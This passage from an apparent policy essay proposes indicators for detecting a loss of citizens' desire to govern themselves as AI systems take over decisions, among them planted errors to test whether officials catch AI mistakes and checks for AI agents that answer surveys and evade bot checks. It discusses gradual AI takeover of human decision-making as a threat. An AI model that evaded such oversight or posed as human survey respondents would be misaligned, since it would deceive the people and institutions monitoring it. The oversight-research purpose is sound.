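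But these measures only show who makes the decisions, not whether people want to make them. The three board members may follow the AI because it is usually right, because they have forty cases to clear by Friday, or because they have stopped caring, and the coalitions would look the same in each case. Every resident could also lose interest in the budget without changing any of the three measures, as long as the rules stayed the same. The measures are evidence about premise 5, that citizens can no longer remove the people in power, and should be used alongside a measure of citizens' desire to govern themselves.

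RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests simpler indicators: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the AI handles. Overrides are the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to misread. Suppose a planning AI makes mistakes in 10% of cases, and officials correct it in 8% of cases. A better version makes mistakes in 2% of cases, and officials correct it in 1%. Overrides have fallen by seven-eighths, mostly because the AI improved, but the share of its mistakes that officials catch has also fallen, from 80% to 50%.

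In real life nobody has a full list of the mistakes, so an auditor could plant some and count how many the officials catch before the decisions take effect. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans.

RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess what new AI models do to human decision-making. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency. The Future of Life Institute's grants under *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* include money for an index of how AI enables power concentration and for a benchmark of whether AI systems could help lock in a power structure. All of these projects examine AI systems or institutions, so citizens' desire to govern themselves could decline for years without changing the results.

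### Nine candidates

The following table lists nine possible indicators. Lead time means how long before power became entrenched the indicator would probably change. The lead times are guesses, because nobody has yet observed the whole process.

| Indicator | Data source | Likely lead time | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for which people would give up a vote | Real offers to a panel of residents | Five years or more | People are short of money |
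| Readiness to act | Panel survey, checked against reactions to real proposals | Three years or more | The proposal was harmless |
| Political efficacy | Repeated polls | Several years | One unpopular government |
| Turnout in minor elections | Election offices | Several years | A dull or uncontested race |
| Consultation responses that people wrote themselves | Council records and follow-up calls | One to three years | People who care let AI do the writing |
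| Ratings of participation | Country experts | Little or none | Experts revise their standards |
| Mistakes that officials catch in AI advice | Decision logs with planted errors | Several years | Many staff are new |
| Share of state revenue from wages | Tax records | Ten years or more | A recession or a tax reform |
| Smallest group of citizens that can overturn a decision | Laws and local rules | Little: entrenchment may have begun | Small councils merge |

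The payment people would accept to give up their vote is the most direct measure of their desire for a say. But Leon would sell a vote he thought was worthless for almost nothing, which would make him look like Tom, who doesn't want a say. The vote therefore has to be binding, ideally over a grant that the researchers themselves hand out. They should also ask what people would accept to give up something unrelated, such as a year's library membership. If both prices fall, people probably just need the money.

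Readiness to act is easier to measure. Researchers can ask people in a survey what they would do if the council made its decisions harder to overrule. Most people will probably overestimate how brave and energetic they would be, so their answers need to be compared with what people do when a council proposes such a change. If the share who say they would object stays at 60% for a decade while the share who do object falls from 10% to 3%, the fall in actual objections deserves more weight, provided the proposals were about equally serious.

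Efficacy has the most data. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026 and found that 78.4% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, including 48.7% who said they had none at all. They are probably right. It is odder that 7.1%, which would be roughly 19 million people, felt they had very much of a say. The poll can't show whether Americans have stopped wanting a say in AI or are furious about not having one, because people with either attitude would answer "not at all".

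A second question, about how much say people want, would help. Suppose 70% want a say in AI policy and 20% feel they have one, a gap of 50 points. If the gap is 20 points ten years later, it could have narrowed because 50% now feel they have a say, which would be a great improvement, or because only 40% still want one. A government could describe either result as a fall in dissatisfaction.

Turnout in minor elections is more informative than turnout in national ones, because minor elections have less publicity and social pressure to bring out people who don't care. Even so, turnout may not fall until some time after people lose interest, since they can keep voting out of habit, and an AI assistant that fills in the ballot makes this easier.

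The best-known ratings come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based in Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. One of its five main indices covers participation. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a participation index is a poor early warning, because power can become more concentrated without any drop in participation. In the United States, the index of legislative constraints on the president lost a third of its value in 2025 and reached its lowest level in over a century, while the electoral parts of democracy stayed stable. V-Dem also recalculates all its past scores every year, so anyone looking for a trend should take every figure from the same edition.

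The share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages belongs in the table because it shows how much a government still depends on people's work, and therefore how much time citizens have to change their minds. It doesn't measure their desire to govern themselves, but a steady fall would make any loss of that desire more urgent. The share could fall because AI replaces workers or because a government decides to tax property more, so the table should also include labour's share of national income.

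### The decline that may not have happened

Researchers' long argument over whether citizens were tiring of democracy shows how such indicators can be misread. *The Democratic Disconnect* (Foa and Mounk, 2016) reported that 72% of Americans born before the Second World War considered it essential to live in a democracy, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. Readers can easily take those figures as evidence of a collapse in support for democracy.

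However, respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 10, and Foa and Mounk counted only those who chose 10. Suppose 60% of one generation answer 10 and 40% answer 9, and in the next generation these shares are reversed. The average falls only from 9.6 to 9.4, but the share counted as finding democracy "essential" falls by 20 points.

Differences between age groups are harder to interpret. Young people may care less about democracy because they are young, in which case they will probably care more as they get older (an age effect). They may care less because of when they grew up, and stay that way (a cohort effect). Or something may have happened recently that affected everyone (a period effect). Since year of birth plus age gives the year of the survey, the three effects can't be separated without a further assumption, however much data there is. A single survey can't even separate age effects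 from cohort effects, because people of the same age were all born at about the same time.

Foa and Mounk compared surveys from different years where they could. The share of Americans in their late teens or early twenties who thought democracy was a bad system for their country rose from 16% in 1995 to 24% in 2011. In Europe the figure for young people rose from 8% to 13%. These comparisons are better evidence of a real change than a single survey, though they don't show whether the change was limited to one generation or happened in everybody.

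In his reply, *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart accepted that faith in democracy had declined but thought this was largely an American period effect. Other researchers later studied 18 European democracies, and published their analysis plan before they had the data to avoid any charge of choosing convenient questions. They found that support for democratic government was stable or rising in nearly all of these countries, though in a few the youngest adults were more open to a strong leader or army rule. In *Democratic Deconsolidation in Developed Democracies*, Foa and Mounk defended the more modest claim that a "mild form" of the decline had occurred in a significant number of rich democracies.

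The newest contribution, *Searching for the Democratic Disconnect* (De Simone, Martini and colleagues, 2026), partly reconciles the two sides. It uses about 55,000 interviews from eight European countries between 1996 and 2022. Support for democracy in the abstract stayed high, but the paper cites research showing that many people support democracy and authoritarian alternatives at the same time. Questions about "democracy" leave respondents to decide what the word means, and few people like to say they are against it. In a 2025 survey that asked about liberal-democratic principles instead, more educated people were more committed to them, and younger people tended to be less so.

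Foa and Mounk seem to have overstated the decline outside the United States, but a stable average can also hide a decline among young people. They found that Americans' overall interest in politics held steady at around 60% between 1990 and 2010, while it fell from 53% to 41% among people aged 16 to 35 and rose from 63% to 67% among everyone older. If growing up with AI weakens the desire for a say in government, early data will probably show a similar pattern.

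The same mistakes are easy to make with AI. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 48% of Americans aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate, compared with 22% of those over 64. This gap doesn't establish that comfort will rise as younger generations replace older ones, because the younger group may grow warier with age, or the older group may become more comfortable after using chatbots for other tasks, such as managing prescriptions.

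Both sides in the argument also measured approval of democracy rather than the desire for self-governance. Surveys such as the Global Dialogues and the Rutgers polls already include questions about what people would let AI decide, and could add one about what they would mind losing.

### Turnout falls by five points

Suppose turnout in the imagined city's council elections falls from 40% to 35%, so that 5,000 fewer residents vote. An analyst should first check for ordinary explanations, such as half the seats being uncontested or the council having moved the election to August.

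If no such cause explains the fall, other measurements can help narrow down the explanation. Exclusion here means that a vote no longer affects what the council does, whatever residents believe.

| Reading | Contentment | Discouragement | Exclusion | Lost desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents think the council would obey a No vote | Yes | No | Usually no | Could be either |
| Records show that it does | Yes | Yes | No | Could be either |
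| Payment for giving up a binding vote | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falling |
| An easy vote that clearly binds | Some take part | Many return after seeing one work | Many take part | Few take part |
| The council proposes to abolish the vote | They object | They object, expecting to lose | They object | Hardly anyone objects |

Only the last three rows show lost desire, and all three require somebody to offer residents something or threaten to take it away. The top two rows help check whether residents who think the council ignores them are right. If the records show that they are wrong, the council has a publicity problem, but if they are right, better publicity would be dishonest.

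The explanation will almost certainly be a mixture of causes. In a hypothetical study that has followed 2,000 residents since before the previous election, 140 people stopped voting and 40 started, which accounts for the five-point fall in turnout. Of the 140, the readings suggest that 65 are contented, 45 are discouraged, 20 have correctly noticed that their votes do nothing, and 10 no longer want a say. Lost desire would then explain about 7% of the people who stopped.

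The other 1,860 people may have changed too. Suppose 60 of those who kept voting now have an assistant fill in the ballot and would sell their vote for a few dollars. Seventy of the 2,000 would then have lost the desire to govern themselves, and the turnout figures would have identified only ten of them.

Readings from several years can also show whether efficacy or desire fell first. Walter stopped believing in planning hearings before he stopped wanting them. If efficacy in the city fell three years ago and the payment is falling now, discouragement may be turning into indifference, and the council might still win people back by starting to act on their objections. If desire fell first, while residents still thought the council listened, a more responsive council probably wouldn't help much, and it would be more useful to look at what had replaced politics in their lives.

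### When AI supplies the answers

AI can hide a decline in civic interest by producing what would normally count as evidence of that interest, such as responses to public consultations. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that checking identities doesn't solve the problem. If everyone has an AI assistant, a real resident can send an eloquent letter on a subject she had never thought about until the assistant offered to write it.

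Telephoning a random hundred of the people named on the letters and asking what they want and why would be better than counting only the letters people wrote themselves. A tenant who gets AI to describe the damp in her flat may care more than a retired lawyer who enjoys writing to the council. If 80 could explain their view five years ago and 45 can now, a rise in letters over that time is weaker evidence of public interest than it seems. The calls would also catch letters sent in the names of people who don't know about them.

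Surveys could have a similar problem. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that, across 6,000 trials, passed 99.8% of checks designed to catch careless people and machines. Coherent answers therefore no longer show that a human gave them. Verasight found that 80% of Americans worry about bots answering the surveys that governments and businesses rely on.

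AI's potential effects on surveys differ from its current ones. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings like Westwood's overstate the case by conflating different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that another study with ties to Prolific found AI agents weren't yet a serious presence. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who studies the quality of survey data, called that study rigorous but thought the larger problem was fraud by people, who sometimes use AI.

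The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 pieces of work they submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of these submissions, and the share didn't detectably rise over the period. Just 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. This is reassuring, although most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

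Less reassuringly, AI had supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference, in 55% of the assisted submissions. Researchers also paid for practically all assisted work, including all 60 submissions that had received a payment decision and whose instructions clearly banned AI. Workers therefore have little financial reason to avoid using it.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, in 270 attempts to fill in surveys. Some refused because surveys ask for people's own opinions. That is welcome, but a company could remove the refusal in the agent's next version.

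Today's levels of AI contamination would do little harm to surveys of whether people want a say, but a rapid increase could hide a decline. As a rough illustration, suppose the true share of people who want a say falls from 70% to 65%, and AI respondents always claim to want one. If AI respondents make up 1% of the sample throughout, the survey shows a fall from 70.3% to 65.4%, which is close to the true change. If their share grows from 1% to 10% over the same period, the survey shows a fall to only 68.5%, which hides about two-thirds of the decline. If it grows to 15%, the survey shows no decline.

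Even without AI, people who lose interest in politics can distort a survey by not answering it. More than half of the Belgians in the study of compulsory voting had dropped out by its last round. Over time, the people still answering a survey about politics will increasingly be those who like politics. Researchers can reduce this bias by putting the questions inside a general survey about health and money, paying people properly, and checking official records to see whether those who left still vote. They should also recruit people by post and interview some of them face to face. If online answers become more civic-minded than face-to-face ones, the online answers are unreliable.

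### A minimum set

Nobody has adopted the following set of measures. It is a proposal, and its thresholds are starting points for argument. A statistics office that ministers can't instruct would follow about 4,000 adults, interview them every year, and add several hundred new 18-year-olds each time. It would record:

- the payment for which they would give up a binding vote on a local grant, compared with the payment for something unrelated
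- how much say they want in public decisions, and how much they think they have
- what they would do if the government made itself harder to overrule, and what they did if it tried
- whether they voted, according to official records, and whether an AI system chose for them.

The office would also publish three more measures, bringing the total to seven: the size of the smallest group of citizens that could overturn a major decision, the share of planted mistakes that officials catch in AI advice, and the share of public revenue that comes from wages. AI companies could add yearly figures on how often users let assistants make value judgements for them, which the study of Claude conversations measured once.

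Surveying the same people repeatedly makes small changes easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 56% to 54% in the share who want a say, the office would need about 9,700 people in each of two surveys of different people. If it asked the same people twice, and one in ten changed their answer, about 1,950 would be enough. Repeated interviews may make people more interested in politics, so each year the office should also put the same questions to a smaller group it has not interviewed before and compare the two groups' answers.

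With seven measures, one will often fall by chance. If each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 30%. Requiring the same measure to give an alarm two years running reduces this to under 2%. A two-year alarm should lead to the diagnosis described above, which involves making real offers to residents and checking whether officials act on objections.

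The office should look at how far a measure has fallen in total, as well as how fast. In the earlier threshold example, the yearly fall shrinks from 16 points to 1 as society crosses the threshold, so the danger would seem to be passing. A total fall of five points in the share who want a say, confirmed by a falling payment, should trigger action even if little changed in the latest year. The same fall among people under 30 should be enough by itself, because they will be voting for another fifty years.

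The first step should be to protect the means of removing those in power. Until the measures recover, or a diagnosis finds a harmless cause, the government couldn't raise signature requirements, weaken recall elections, postpone audits or sign AI contracts that its successor can't cancel. A false alarm would delay some rule changes by a few years, a small harm compared with discovering too late that the alarm was real. Parliament would have to pass these restrictions in advance, while plenty of people still cared about self-government. Governments should not respond with an advertising campaign about civic duty, because that might improve survey answers for a year without changing what anybody would give up to keep governing themselves.

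Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers also consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the five-member board, a rule might require at least three people to support any decision. But three people who all copy the AI would satisfy that rule. The threshold should count only members who write down their own view before they see the AI's recommendation and who regularly catch planted mistakes. Boudreaux told RAND about a similar personal habit of setting out ideas before asking an AI model anything, for fear of simply accepting whatever it offers.

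They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. The city could run a yearly drill in which its staff draft one department's budget in eight weeks without the AI service, and residents vote on the result. If the staff can't finish, or the draft is much worse than the AI's, the city would delegate nothing further until it had hired and trained enough people to pass. The drill should cover a different department each year, because a council that knew which one was next could keep skilled staff there and cut them everywhere else.
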